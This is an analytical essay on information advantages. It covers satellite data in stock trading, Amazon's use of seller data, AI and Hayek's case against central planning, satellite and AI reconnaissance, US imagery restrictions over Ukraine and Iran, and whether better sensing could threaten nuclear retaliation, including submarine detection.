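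Their data cover 44 large US retailers and about 67,000 shops from 2011 to 2017. For each retailer and quarter, they divided the number of parked cars by the number of spaces and compared the result with the figure for the same shops a year earlier. At Target, for example, cars filled 26.9% of the spaces in the third quarter of 2015 and 26.4% a year later, a fall of about 2%. The counts are imperfect because the satellites pass over between late morning and early afternoon, clouds and trees hide some cars, and underground car parks don't appear in the images.

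Even so, the counts helped predict sales. When a retailer's growth in parked cars was one standard deviation higher (about 5 percentage points), its growth in sales at existing shops was about 0.8 percentage points higher. This held after allowing for the previous quarter's sales growth and the share price. Falling car numbers were a much stronger signal than rising ones.

Katona and colleagues then tested a trading strategy. Each quarter, it buys shares in the 25% of retailers with the best change in car numbers and sells short shares in the 25% with the worst. A short seller borrows shares, sells them and hopes to buy them back for less. Over the three days around the retailers' earnings announcements, the shares bought beat comparable shares by 1.7%, and the shares sold short did 3.1% worse than comparable shares. The two sides together earned about 4.8%, and the fees for borrowing shares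 made almost no difference.

Anyone was allowed to buy the data, but only a large investor could profit from them. They cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, not including processing. At the average return, a fund that put $10 million into each side every quarter would gain about $1.9 million a year, ignoring other trading costs. An investor who put $10,000 into each side would gain about $1,900.

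Real traders seem to have used the information. In the five trading days before a retailer with falling car numbers reported its earnings, short sellers borrowed many more of its shares, while individual investors bought more of those shares than they sold. To check whether the satellites were responsible, Katona and colleagues compared retailers before and after satellite coverage began, using similar retailers without coverage as a control. With coverage, short sellers got better at targeting retailers that were about to report bad news, and individuals' purchases predicted results less well. The gap between buying and selling prices also widened around earnings reports, which raised costs for everyone who traded then. This is consistent with Kyle's model, in which suspicion of informed trading makes each order move the price further.

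Satellite coverage had no detectable effect, on average, on how early prices reflected a retailer's results, although defenders of such trading often say that it makes prices more accurate. An effect appeared only gradually, as more investors used such data. This fits the earlier result that a lone informed trader reveals less through the price than several competing ones. Katona and colleagues cite a study of crude oil in which prices reacted more strongly to official inventory figures after cloudy weeks, when satellites could not measure the tanks well. In clear weeks, traders had apparently worked out much of the news already.

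The retailers themselves may also lose. *Is Information Risk Priced*, a later study, used cloud cover to measure the information gap between investors and found that retailers with a wider gap had higher share returns afterwards. This is probably because investors pay less for a share when they fear trading against someone better informed, which makes it more expensive for the company to raise money.

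This is good evidence that unequal access to data can move money from less informed investors to better informed ones, but the advantage was narrow. It applied to one kind of firm for a few days each quarter, and it gave the funds no control over the retailers. Quartz, reporting on an early version of the study, expected the advantage to fade as new sellers drove down the price of the images.

### Amazon and its sellers

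A platform resembles the port town's banker more than a hedge fund, because it keeps the records of firms it also competes with. Amazon runs a marketplace for independent sellers and sells its own goods there. In November 2020 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, took the preliminary view that Amazon was abusing this position in France and Germany.

The Commission objected to Amazon's use of data that sellers could not see about one another, such as how many units each had ordered and shipped, its revenue, how many people had looked at its offers and what customers had claimed under guarantees. According to the Commission, this data flowed into the automated systems of Amazon's retail business, which used it to adjust its offers. Independent sellers risk money when they try new products. Amazon could avoid much of that cost by waiting to see which products sold and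 concentrating on those.

Amazon disagreed with the Commission's view but offered commitments, which the Commission made legally binding in December 2022. Amazon promised that neither its employees nor its automated tools would use non-public data about independent sellers' activities on the marketplace in its competing retail business. This commitment lasts five years. Amazon also promised to treat sellers equally when choosing the most prominent offer on a product page, to display a second offer prominently if it differs enough in price or delivery, and to make access to Prime fairer. If Amazon breaks its commitments, the Commission can fine it up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover without first proving that it broke competition law.

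The case ended in commitments, so the Commission never made a final finding that Amazon had broken the law, and it did not establish how much sellers had lost. The settlement is therefore more useful as an example of a remedy than as evidence of wrongdoing or harm. Amazon still collects the data, which it needs to run the marketplace, but one part of the company may no longer use them against the sellers. Outsiders will find it difficult to check whether Amazon complies, because a decision to stock a popular product looks much the same whether it came from private sales records or a public bestseller list.

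### Does a data advantage compound?

If a firm's data improve its product, the product attracts more users, who supply more data. Farrell and Newman describe this loop at Google, where people who search also provide the data that improve the service. If nothing slowed the loop, a small early lead could grow into permanent dominance.

One limit on the advantage of having more data is statistical. The typical error of an average is σ/√n, where σ measures how much individual cases vary and n is the number of cases, so halving the error takes four times as much data. Suppose a lender wants to know how often a certain kind of borrower defaults, and the true rate is 5%. The table shows the typical error in the lender's estimate, and what that error amounts to on a £1,000 loan if the lender loses everything in a default.

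| Past borrowers | Typical error (percentage points) | Error per £1,000 lent |
|---|---|---|
| 475 | 1.0 | £10.00 |
| 1,900 | 0.5 | £5.00 |
| 7,600 | 0.25 | £2.50 |
| 30,400 | 0.125 | £1.25 |

Suppose each lender adds its typical error to the price of a loan as a safety margin. A lender with 1,900 past borrowers can undercut one with 475 by £5, which may be enough to win customers. If both grow sixteenfold, the larger one still has four times as much data, but it can undercut its rival by only £1.25. Fewer customers will switch for that, so the feedback loop between data and customers slows down. Larger AI models follow a similar pattern. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) cites research in which performance improves as a power law of data, computing and model size, so each equal proportional improvement requires multiplying the inputs again.

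The square-root rule limits the value of extra data less than it seems to. A lender with 30,400 borrowers can sort them into 64 groups by trade, region and age, which leaves 475 in each and brings the error for each group back to a full percentage point. At that size, more data would again improve the estimates a lot. Lenders also compete for the same borrowers. If one lender knows that a borrower is risky and refuses him, he goes to another that has underestimated the risk. The less accurate lender therefore ends up with the bad loans, and a modest gap in accuracy can cost it more than one would expect from the table.

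More data of the same kind cannot correct a systematic mistake. A million more photographs taken around noon would not show evening shoppers, but a few weeks of payment records might. Combining sources can therefore help more than enlarging one of them. Katona and colleagues found that investors who combined RS Metrics' counts with those of a competitor could trade even more profitably, although both companies got their images from the same satellites.

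Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) argue in *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* that concentration has "no natural limit" because every combination of market actors is more powerful than the sum of its parts. This is too strong as a claim about accuracy, because if two lenders with equally large records of the same kind of borrower merge, their typical error falls by only 29%.

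Vincent and colleagues, however, are mainly concerned with bargaining power. They argue that because information is cheap to copy, competition pushes its price towards zero, and journalists or researchers who produce it struggle to get paid. The firms best placed to profit are those with the capital to use information on a large scale, and AI makes this easier by extracting more value from whatever is public. Vincent and colleagues therefore want producers to bargain collectively. Their account of who gets paid is plausible, but it rests on argument rather than measurement. Cheap copying also threatens the large firms, since, as they point out, AI companies train models on the output of their competitors' leading models.

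The most durable leads in this section come mainly from network effects rather than accuracy. Banks joined SWIFT because other banks had joined, and would have done so even if SWIFT had never analysed a message. Facebook's users stay because their friends are there. The data are a by-product of these networks, which rivals cannot easily copy, and a rival given the same data would still lack the users.

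### Can dispersed knowledge move to the centre?

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that nobody could collect all the knowledge needed to run an economy. He was answering economists who believed that a planning board could set prices and production targets efficiently. Hayek replied that much useful knowledge concerns particular times and places, such as a lorry about to travel half empty or spare stock in a back room. By the time an official has written it down and sent it to the capital, it may no longer be true. Other knowledge consists of skills and judgements that people cannot put into words. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make the decisions, and that market prices coordinate those decisions.

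Brynjolfsson and Hitzig argue that AI weakens both parts of this case. It can turn local know-how into data that a headquarters can copy, by digitising records, learning from the behaviour of skilled workers and finding patterns that no human had noticed. It also lets the headquarters process far more information than human managers could. Walmart's headquarters, with sales data from every till, may now know more about local demand than a shopkeeper does.

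Their model shows what the argument depends on. Two café managers and a headquarters each decide how much effort to put into the business, and then bargain over the proceeds. Whoever owns a café can keep using it if the bargaining fails. Let λ be the factor by which central coordination multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α the share of the uncoordinated return that she could earn without the headquarters. The bargaining rule, which pays everyone their average contribution over every order in which they might have joined, gives weight 1/6 to what a manager produces with the headquarters and 1/2 to what she produces alone. Central ownership gives her the stronger incentive if

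λ/6 > 1/6 + α/2, or λ > 1 + 3α.

The headquarters always has a stronger incentive when it owns the cafés, so this condition is enough to make central ownership more productive. If a manager could earn 20% of the return alone, the condition requires coordination to raise the return by more than 60%. In Hayek's world, the headquarters can own the ovens but not the manager's knowledge of the neighbourhood. The ovens are useless without that knowledge, so local ownership is always better. Once AI can copy the knowledge, whether central ownership is more productive depends on the condition above.

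With N managers and a headquarters that can process information from only K cafés, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K)(1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)).

Suppose there are 100 cafés, α is still 20%, and coordination raises the return by half. The condition holds only if the headquarters can handle at least 81 of them. Better AI raises K, so it can shift the advantage to the centre even if the cafés don't change.

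Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also give historical examples of information technology moving decisions to the centre. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake and when to give away samples. Walmart connected its stores to its head office by satellite from 1987, and central managers decided what each store would stock. The four largest US retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15% in the 1970s to more than 40%. However, most of the change came before modern AI, and retail chains also grew for other reasons, such as their power to negotiate with suppliers.

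Goldfarb, in *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, replies that knowledge can also move from the centre outwards. A café chain's headquarters often has the skills that are hard to copy, such as marketing and managing suppliers, while the local manager follows a manual. If AI can supply the headquarters' skills, the manager may no longer need the chain. Goldfarb cites an experiment in which individuals with AI matched teams without it, and a survey in which 40% of US adults under 65 had used generative AI by late 2024. He also doubts that a model of ownership within a firm can settle Hayek's dispute about whole economies.

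Brynjolfsson and Hitzig allow for copying in the other direction, but they expect centralization to prevail where coordination matters a lot. Goldfarb answers that online marketplaces such as Shopify already coordinate payments and deliveries while leaving business decisions to thousands of small sellers. He is right that coordination doesn't require central ownership. But the Amazon case shows that a platform can see all its sellers' results even when they make their own decisions, so power over information can still become concentrated.

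Part of Hayek's argument holds even if AI improves. *Would AI-enabled communism work*, a Khaleej Times column by the economist Daron Acemoglu, quotes Hayek's remark that the knowledge he meant "cannot enter into statistics". A model can learn from what a shopkeeper has done, but it cannot record a judgement she has not yet had to make. People also have reasons to hide what they know. Colbert's officials had to ask about wealth in provinces where everyone knew the answers might affect their taxes, and a café manager who expects headquarters to copy her best ideas may keep them to herself.

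Copying what people know may also discourage them from learning more. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models an economy in which people rely on AI advice. If the advice is accurate enough, and people readily respond by putting less effort into learning, general knowledge eventually disappears even though each person still receives good advice. The result is theoretical, and sharing human knowledge more effectively makes the collapse less likely in the model. But it points to a weakness in central control, because a headquarters that makes every decision gives its managers little reason to discover anything new for it to copy.

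## Satellites and sensors: seeing an opponent's forces

Colbert's officials had to ask people what they owned, and people could lie. A satellite can photograph an army without its cooperation, although the army can still hide or use decoys. By the early 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union were photographing each other from orbit. Muszyński-Sulima (2023), in *Cold War in Space*, argues that this ended the shortage of intelligence both had faced in the early Cold War. Governments kept a near monopoly on such images until the 1980s. In April 1986, after Moscow had quieted rumours of a leak at its Chernobyl nuclear plant, news outlets broadcast pictures of the disaster from a US civilian satellite and a French commercial one (Wilson, 2021).

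### Cameras, radar and radio receivers

An optical satellite is a telescope that points at the ground. Its resolution is the size of the smallest detail it can separate, and the physics of light limits this to about

1.22 λh/D,

where λ is the wavelength of the light, h is the satellite's height and D is the width of its main mirror. Visible light has a wavelength of about half a thousandth of a millimetre. From a height of 600 km, a mirror 1.1 m wide can therefore separate details about 0.33 m across. WorldView-3, a commercial satellite that went into orbit in 2014, takes pictures at roughly this resolution. A tank covers about 20 pixels by 10 in such a picture, which is enough to recognise it as a tank. Optical satellites need daylight and a clear sky.

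Radar satellites work at night and through cloud because they send out their own radio pulses and record the echoes. But a typical radar wavelength is 3 cm, about 60,000 times longer than that of visible light, so by the same formula a radar at 600 km would need an antenna 22 km wide to separate details 1 m across. Engineers solve this problem with synthetic aperture radar, in which the satellite records echoes from many points along its path and a computer combines them as if one very long antenna had received them all. Metal vehicles reflect radar strongly and stand out, but the images are grainy and take more skill to read than photographs.

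Other satellites listen for radio signals from air-defence radars, jammers and ships. A signal reaches each satellite in a group at a slightly different time, and a computer uses these differences to work out the transmitter's position. The differences are very small because radio waves travel 300 m in a millionth of a second. This method finds only units that are transmitting, so a commander can defeat it by ordering radio silence.

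### How often, and how late

A constellation's revisit time is how long it takes to photograph the same place again. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about an hour and a half, but the Earth turns beneath it, and a telescope that captures fine detail covers only a narrow strip. WorldView-3 needs just over a day, at best, to return to a given place. The US company Planet Labs can photograph most of the Earth's land once a day because it operates more than 200 satellites, according to the Columbia Journalism Review article *Blind Spots* (2026), but its daily pictures show less detail than WorldView-3's.

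Figures for government satellites are older and less certain. A US Air Force report that Wilson cites counted 666 reconnaissance and remote-sensing satellites belonging to 38 countries in 2018. The number outside the United States had tripled in a decade, from nearly 100. Governments keep the performance of their best satellites secret, so it is hard to tell from a count what each country can see.

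An image also takes time to reach a commander. Someone has to request it, the satellite has to pass over the target and send the data to a ground station, and an analyst has to interpret the result. *U.S. Space Power and Alliance Dynamics in the Cold War* (Bateman, 2025) shows that the need for ground stations in particular places strongly shaped US foreign policy. A host country that expelled the Americans could weaken US reconnaissance or early warning over part of the globe.

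Delay matters most when the target moves. Fifteen minutes after a satellite photographs a lorry driving at 30 km/h, the lorry could be anywhere in a circle of about 180 square kilometres. After an hour the circle covers 2,800 square kilometres, and after four hours 45,000, a little more than the area of Denmark. Roads and terrain narrow the search, but each doubling of the delay still roughly quadruples the area. Satellites are therefore much better at finding airfields and depots than at following vehicles.

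### Twenty launchers in a million tiles

Suppose an army wants to find 20 rocket launchers in a region divided into a million image tiles. A person who spent ten seconds on each tile would need about 2,800 hours. The army has software that finds 95% of launchers and raises a false alarm on only 0.1% of empty tiles (these rates are invented). The software finds 19 launchers but also flags about 1,000 empty tiles, so only one alert in 54 is right. False alarms outnumber hits because there are 50,000 empty tiles for every launcher.

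If an analyst takes five minutes to check each alert, checking the whole list takes 85 hours. The software has saved her a lot of work, but the launchers may have left before she finishes.

The army can shorten the list with a second sensor. Suppose a radar has the same error rates as the camera and makes its mistakes independently, so it is no more likely to be wrong about a tile the camera gets wrong than about any other. The chance that both find a launcher is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. The chance that both raise a false alarm on an empty tile is 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. If the army acts only on tiles that both sensors flag, it finds 18 launchers and gets about one false alarm. The analyst can check all 19 alerts in an hour and a half.

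| Rule for raising an alert | Launchers found | False alarms | Alerts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | 19 | 1,000 | 2% |
| Camera or radar | 20 | 2,000 | 1% |
| Camera and radar | 18 | 1 | 95% |
| Camera and radar, with 100 decoys | 18 | 101 | 15% |

The last row shows what happens if the enemy puts out 100 dummy launchers with enough metal to return a strong radar echo, and every one fools both sensors. The two sensors now make the same mistakes, so multiplying their error rates no longer gives their combined error rate. An army that fired one missile at every alert would use 119 missiles to hit 18 launchers.

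Testing the sensors one at a time would barely reveal the problem, because the decoys raise each sensor's false-alarm rate only from 0.10% to 0.11%. But they raise the rate at which both give a false alarm at once about a hundredfold. Sensors can also make the same mistake without an enemy deceiving them. The same shadow may cause errors in two optical satellites' detections, and two programs may miss the same objects because their developers trained them on the same pictures.

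The army could respond by listening for radio signals, or by watching for several days to see which launchers never move. The enemy would then have to fit its decoys with transmitters and tow them around, which takes money and fuel. Which side gains the advantage depends on who can add the next countermeasure more cheaply.

### What AI adds in current use

In 2017 the US Defense Department started Project Maven because drones were recording video faster than analysts could watch it. Maven's software labels vehicles and other objects so that analysts can check its findings instead of scanning every frame. *Sensing the Threat* (Pierson, 2026) calls Maven the most significant US attempt to automate this work and argues that the armed forces should make "machine-first detection" the default. It also proposes putting the software on satellites, so that they send down findings instead of whole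 images.

Pierson is an advocate. She used to direct analysis at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which handles US satellite imagery and mapping. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a think tank that presses for faster US adoption of AI, published her paper, and Vantor, which sells satellite images, supplied the graphics.

She argues that the technology is mature and that institutions are holding it back. Secrecy rules keep developers from getting the images they need to retrain their models. Analysts are personally accountable for their judgements, so they prefer to check everything by hand. Purchasing rules prevent changes to a model once officials have approved it. These obstacles are plausible, and she is well placed to describe them because she has run such an organisation.

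Her evidence that the technology is ready is weaker. She reports that automated detection made targeting much faster and required fewer people in the Scarlet Dragon exercises, but she gives no figures for either. Some of her points also suggest that the obstacles are partly technical. Choosing a target may require telling a T-72 tank from a T-90, which takes detailed and carefully labelled training images. Models can also go out of date quickly because adversaries modify their equipment and use deception.

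Pierson describes Chinese systems that combine satellite images with coastal sensors and ships' identification signals to watch the South China Sea. The software learns what normal traffic looks like and flags loitering ships and new construction on disputed reefs. It can give early warning even if it misclassifies some vessels. An analyst can tolerate far more false alarms when the next step is another look than when it is a missile strike.

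Pierson also writes that the war in Ukraine proved "beyond question" that computer vision and commercial imagery can work on a large scale. The evidence for the imagery is strong. According to *Intelligence in a Transparent World*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, commercial images helped expose the Russian build-up well before the February 2022 invasion. Allies could share these images without first deciding which secrets the images might reveal.

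Many of the other gains that CSIS describes came from people with ordinary phones. By one estimate, 260,000 Ukrainians reported Russian positions through a government app in the first month. Commanders also found village shops on Google Maps and rang the owners to ask where the Russians were. Local reports like these are a good check on satellite images, because a decoy that fools a satellite may not fool someone nearby. These examples don't show how much AI added. The clearest Ukrainian example of AI's contribution is still the drones that steered themselves through jamming, although someone had to find their targets first.

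Annett and Giordano (2026) go further than Pierson. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, they claim that superiority now comes less from better sensors than from control of the systems that filter data and present options to commanders. They offer this as opinion, without measurements. The claim fits the launcher example in one respect, since a commander who receives 1,019 alerts depends heavily on the system that ranks them, but that system cannot find a launcher that every sensor missed.

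Better filtering also doesn't help if the people in charge have already made up their minds. Before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, an Israeli analyst reported that a Hamas training exercise matched an attack plan Israel had obtained. CSIS concludes that Israel's intelligence collection worked but its interpretation failed.

### Ukraine's six days without US images

A country that depends on someone else's satellites can lose access to images at a bad moment. Ukraine got many of its images through Global Enhanced GEOINT Delivery (GEGD), an online service the NGA uses to share commercial images bought by the US government. More than 55 partner countries use it. Ukrainian forces relied on the images to track Russian troops and assess strike damage, according to Malay Mail (2025).

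In early March 2025, after a public quarrel between President Trump and President Zelensky in the Oval Office, the United States halted military aid to Ukraine and stopped sharing intelligence with it. A Ukrainian military source told ABC News that Ukrainian forces lost access to satellite images on 6 March (Seyler, 2025). On 12 March, users told the Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi that access was coming back (Euromaidan Press, *Vital Maxar satellite imagery restores critical access to Ukraine*, 2025), so the cut-off lasted about six days.

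The suspension of Ukraine's GEGD accounts was narrower than some headlines suggested. DW's *US company Maxar blocks Ukrainian access to satellite imagery* (2025) named Maxar, which hosts GEGD, but the company said the US government had decided to suspend the accounts. Maxar's other contracts continued. Ukraine could still buy images directly from commercial suppliers, according to Breaking Defense's *NGA suspends Ukraine’s access to commercial satellite imagery* (2025). It had no such substitute for classified US intelligence, which the wider pause also covered.

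On 11 March, Ukraine said it was ready to accept a US proposal for a 30-day ceasefire, and the United States agreed to resume aid and intelligence sharing. The pressure appears to have worked, but the United States was withholding weapons, secret intelligence and images at the same time, so nobody can say how much withholding the images contributed. The images were probably the easiest of the three to replace.

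The episode also gave other governments a reason to depend less on the United States. CJR reports that companies such as Vantor, then called Maxar, saw more interest from governments that wanted their own satellites and data.

### Images withheld during the Iran war

In 2026 the US government tried to limit what the companies' other customers could see. The United States and Israel began an air campaign against Iran at the end of February. On 2 March, CNN published satellite images of a command post in Kuwait where an Iranian drone had killed six US service members, before the Pentagon had given details. Other outlets used satellite images to show that the United States had probably carried out a strike on an Iranian school that killed 175 people.

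On 6 March, Planet announced a four-day delay on new images of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones. Five days later it extended the delay to 14 days and added all of Iran. It said it wanted to stop adversaries from using the images to attack allied personnel and civilians. At that point, Planet and Vantor said no government had ordered them to restrict access, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. On 4 April, Planet told customers that the US government had asked all imagery providers to withhold images of the region indefinitely. Planet complied with the voluntary request and released images only case by case. Vantor tightened its access rules but said it had received no explicit request.

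Planet had restored its Middle East imagery by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). But at the end of November, Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that Planet was limiting images at Washington's request, including those of Gaza and southern Lebanon, which help people assess harm to civilians.

The US government has a formal power to do this, known to officials as "shutter control". Since 1992 every US operator of commercial imaging satellites has needed a federal licence, which lets the government order the company to withhold images on national security grounds. CJR reports that the government has never formally used this power. It has had other ways to get what it wants, since it is the companies' main customer, according to a New York Times report relayed by NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие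 спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). Defence and intelligence work is also the fastest-growing part of Planet's business. A voluntary request avoids the legal limits on a formal order, which must cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary.

The restrictions did little to limit what Iran could see. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used images from any US company. Iran had acquired a satellite from a Chinese firm in 2024, and in May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese companies for supplying Iran with imagery. Iran also published its own satellite pictures of damage to bases that US forces used. Washington Post reporters checked these pictures against older Planet images and new, lower-resolution ones from Europe's Copernicus satellites. The reporters found damage to 217 structures and 11 pieces of equipment at 15 US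 military sites, much more than anyone had publicly acknowledged.

Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay was enough to stop Iran from using the images for targeting. He suspected that embarrassment was the reason for withholding them for longer. His argument holds for anything that moves, but a month-old picture can still show which radars an attack has destroyed. That would have been a stronger reason for secrecy if Iran had not already had such pictures. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, in an interview published as *It probably will start a precedent*, also thought the policy affected the American public more than the battlefield.

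Journalists could also turn to Airbus, which sells single high-resolution images for a few hundred dollars, or to Copernicus, whose radar images are free. These substitutes were slower and less complete than Planet's daily coverage. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told CJR that independent checks matter most in the first one to three days after a strike, while the facts are still in dispute.

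Withholding images worked better when there were fewer sellers. Iraq was buying French satellite images when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. France then refused to sell, which gave the United States a temporary monopoly on detailed views of the battlefield, according to *When the Enemy Has Our Eyes*. In October 2001 the Pentagon bought all the available time on the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan in high resolution.

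Neither method would work as well now. Kevin O'Connell, whom NEWSru.co.il identifies as head of the US Office of Space Commerce, pointed out that China could easily supply images of the same areas. The House Intelligence Committee has nevertheless asked the Pentagon and the director of national intelligence for a plan to regulate the whole commercial imagery industry. Each restriction gives customers a reason to find another supplier, as exclusion from SWIFT does. Some experts told CJR that US companies could lose business to foreign ones.

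### Do reconnaissance satellites prevent attacks?

Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke argue that reconnaissance satellites make war less likely because they make surprise harder. Their 2021 study in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* compared which countries had these satellites between 1950 and 2010 with data on military disputes between states. Countries with satellites were less likely to be attacked in a major dispute, even after the study accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries.

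Early and Gartzke's explanation depends on the fact that a satellite, unlike a human spy, remains useful after its target knows about it. A government planning an invasion therefore knows that its victim will probably see the troops gathering. Satellites also help attackers, but Early and Gartzke argue that when both sides can see an advantage and the weaker side cannot easily remove it, the weaker side tends to make concessions instead of going to war.

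The study covers six decades but is observational. Countries that can build reconnaissance satellites differ from others in many ways, and statistical controls may not capture all of them. The first three countries with these satellites, the United States, the Soviet Union and China, also had nuclear weapons, which could deter attackers on their own. In their summaries, Early and Gartzke call the effect statistically significant but don't give its size. They also report in Good Authority, a political science website, that a limited test suggested commercial imagery reduces the risk of attack too. That test used only about ten years of data, because high-quality commercial images became widely available around 2000.

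Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 was a hard case for the theory. During the build-up, Early and Gartzke suggested in their Good Authority article that the size of the force Russia would need without surprise might make Putin hesitate. Russia attacked even though Ukraine, which had only just put its own reconnaissance satellite into orbit, could see the Russian forces in commercial and US images.

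In a later article for 360info, Early and Gartzke replied that even a generally effective deterrent sometimes fails, just as security cameras record crimes they didn't prevent. One invasion can't refute a claim about averages, but it doesn't support the claim either. They argue more convincingly that the images helped Ukraine after the war began. US and British warnings forced Russian commanders to change their plans, pictures of the advance increased support for sanctions, and Ukrainian units with anti-tank missiles needed to know where the columns were.

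Early and Gartzke acknowledge that satellites show what a government is doing but not why. Everyone could see the Russian troops on Ukraine's border in early 2022, but many observers still thought Putin was bluffing.

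## Could better sensing remove the threat of nuclear retaliation?

A state that could find every one of a rival's nuclear weapons might be able to destroy them all before the rival fired any. Strategists call an attack on an opponent's nuclear weapons counterforce. The rival's protection is its second strike, which is retaliation with whatever weapons survive. If better sensing alone can bring strategic dominance anywhere, it is probably here, because nuclear powers already have weapons that can destroy a launcher once they locate it.

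*A Stable Nuclear Future?* (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019) quotes Schelling's rule that the nuclear balance is stable only when neither side could, by striking first, destroy the other's ability to strike back. According to the paper, that ability survives largely because submarines and mobile missiles are hard to find and to track for long enough to hit them.

### Silos, hiding places and numbers

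States have protected their nuclear weapons by putting them in reinforced silos, by moving and hiding them, and by having many of them. *The New Era of Counterforce* (Lieber and Press, 2017) argued that all three were weakening. Missiles had become accurate enough to destroy silos, better sensors were making weapons harder to hide, and arms reductions since the Cold War had left fewer weapons to hit.

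*Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age* (2017), the two men's summary of their article for the Belfer Center, gives a warhead from a US submarine about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. Firing one warhead at each of 200 silos would have left about 182 standing in 1985 and about 20 in 2017. If misses are independent, two warheads per silo at the 2017 rate would leave about two silos, and three per silo would have about an 82% chance of destroying all 200.

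This change came from better missile guidance and more accurate submarine navigation. Better sensing of the enemy contributed little, since silos don't move and satellites found them long ago. A state with vulnerable silos can also fire its missiles as soon as it detects an attack, before the warheads land. Under this policy, called launch on warning, a false alarm could start a nuclear war.

Lieber and Press have less exact evidence about hidden forces. In the 1991 Gulf War, the US-led coalition had great difficulty finding Iraq's mobile missiles. Lieber and Press point out that the United States now has better radar satellites, drones and ground sensors, and sends the data to commanders much faster. They still call finding mobile forces a major challenge, and accept that strong countries can keep their arsenals safe. Their main warning is about weaker countries with small arsenals.

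### The arithmetic of a hundred launchers

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker finds and destroys each one with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that none survives is p¹⁰⁰.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number of survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

A 95% chance of destroying each launcher would almost guarantee retaliation, although that success rate would be excellent in most battles. For a 99% chance that no launcher survives, the attacker would need a 99.99% chance of destroying each one.

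In practice, the attacker's failures will often be linked, which makes a perfect strike more likely but leaves more survivors when a strike fails. Suppose the launchers shelter in ten groups of ten, and the attacker either finds a whole group or misses all of it. If it finds each group 99% of the time, the chance that none survives rises from 37% to 90%. The average number of survivors is still one, but an attack that fails now leaves at least ten launchers. In the extreme case, a single flaw in the attacker's software could hide all 100, so that the attack destroys every launcher 99% of the time and none the other 1%.

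The attacker may also be wrong about p. Suppose it believes p is 99.9%, but there is a 10% chance that the defender has a way to hide launchers that the attacker doesn't know about, which would lower p to 90% for every launcher. The chance that none survives then falls from 90% to 81%. More importantly, if the defender does have such a method, about ten launchers survive.

A 10% chance of retaliation may be enough to deter an attack. A leader who weighed gains and losses by their probability would hold back if the harm from retaliation would be more than nine times the gain from success. Losing several cities would outweigh almost any gain by that much. For this reason, optimists about deterrence believe that even a vulnerable arsenal deters strongly, according to *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, published by Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies.

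*Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won't end nuclear deterrence* (2026), an 80,000 Hours interview with two policy researchers, describes the rival view, known as damage limitation, which has long been US policy. Its supporters see a huge difference between losing two cities and losing twenty, so they think a strike that destroyed most of an enemy's arsenal could still be useful. Better sensing cannot settle this dispute, because how much damage a government would accept depends on who leads it and what is at stake.

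### Finding submarines

Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so navies search for submarines mostly by listening. Low-frequency sound travels a long way, but the ocean distorts it, and commercial shipping adds background noise. According to 80,000 Hours, nuclear-powered submarines are so hard to detect that they sometimes collide with each other.

Missile submarines have not always been so safe. Between the 1960s and the 1980s, the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open ocean. Lieber and Press write that in some periods the Navy followed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. But the Soviet Union also had missiles on land, and Winter-Levy thinks the United States was never able to disarm it in one strike.

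AI could help find submarines by combining weak signals. A steel hull slightly disturbs the Earth's magnetic field, and a moving submarine may leave a faint wake on the surface that radar satellites can pick up. Underwater drones could then follow a submarine that other sensors have found. Winter-Levy and Lalwani reply that most such drones have little endurance and cannot communicate far without revealing their position. Covering an ocean would take enormous numbers of them, some in waters where the other side could sabotage them. A navy can also create decoys by playing recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers.

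Nuclear fission in a submarine's reactor produces antineutrinos, particles that the crew cannot block because they pass through seawater and almost everything else. They nearly always pass through detectors too, so a useful detector needs a huge tank of liquid. Very occasionally, an antineutrino strikes a proton in the tank and causes two flashes of light about a ten-thousandth of a second apart.

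In *Locating nuclear-powered submarines with antineutrinos*, Hallsjö (2026) calculated how well a 20,000-tonne detector would work 300 m down in the Strait of Gibraltar, simplified to a channel 6 km wide. In the main example, a submarine with a 100-megawatt reactor passes about 3 km from the detector at 18 knots. It causes an average of 1.6 detections in six hours, compared with 0.1 from other sources. If the operators raise the alarm at two detections, they catch the submarine 51% of the time and get a false alarm in 0.55% of six-hour periods, or about once every six weeks. Three detectors would give a much clearer signal.

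A submarine could reduce its chance of detection by slowing down, because its reactor would produce less power. Under Hallsjö's main assumptions, halving the speed to 9 knots cuts the signal to a quarter and the chance of detection to roughly 10%.

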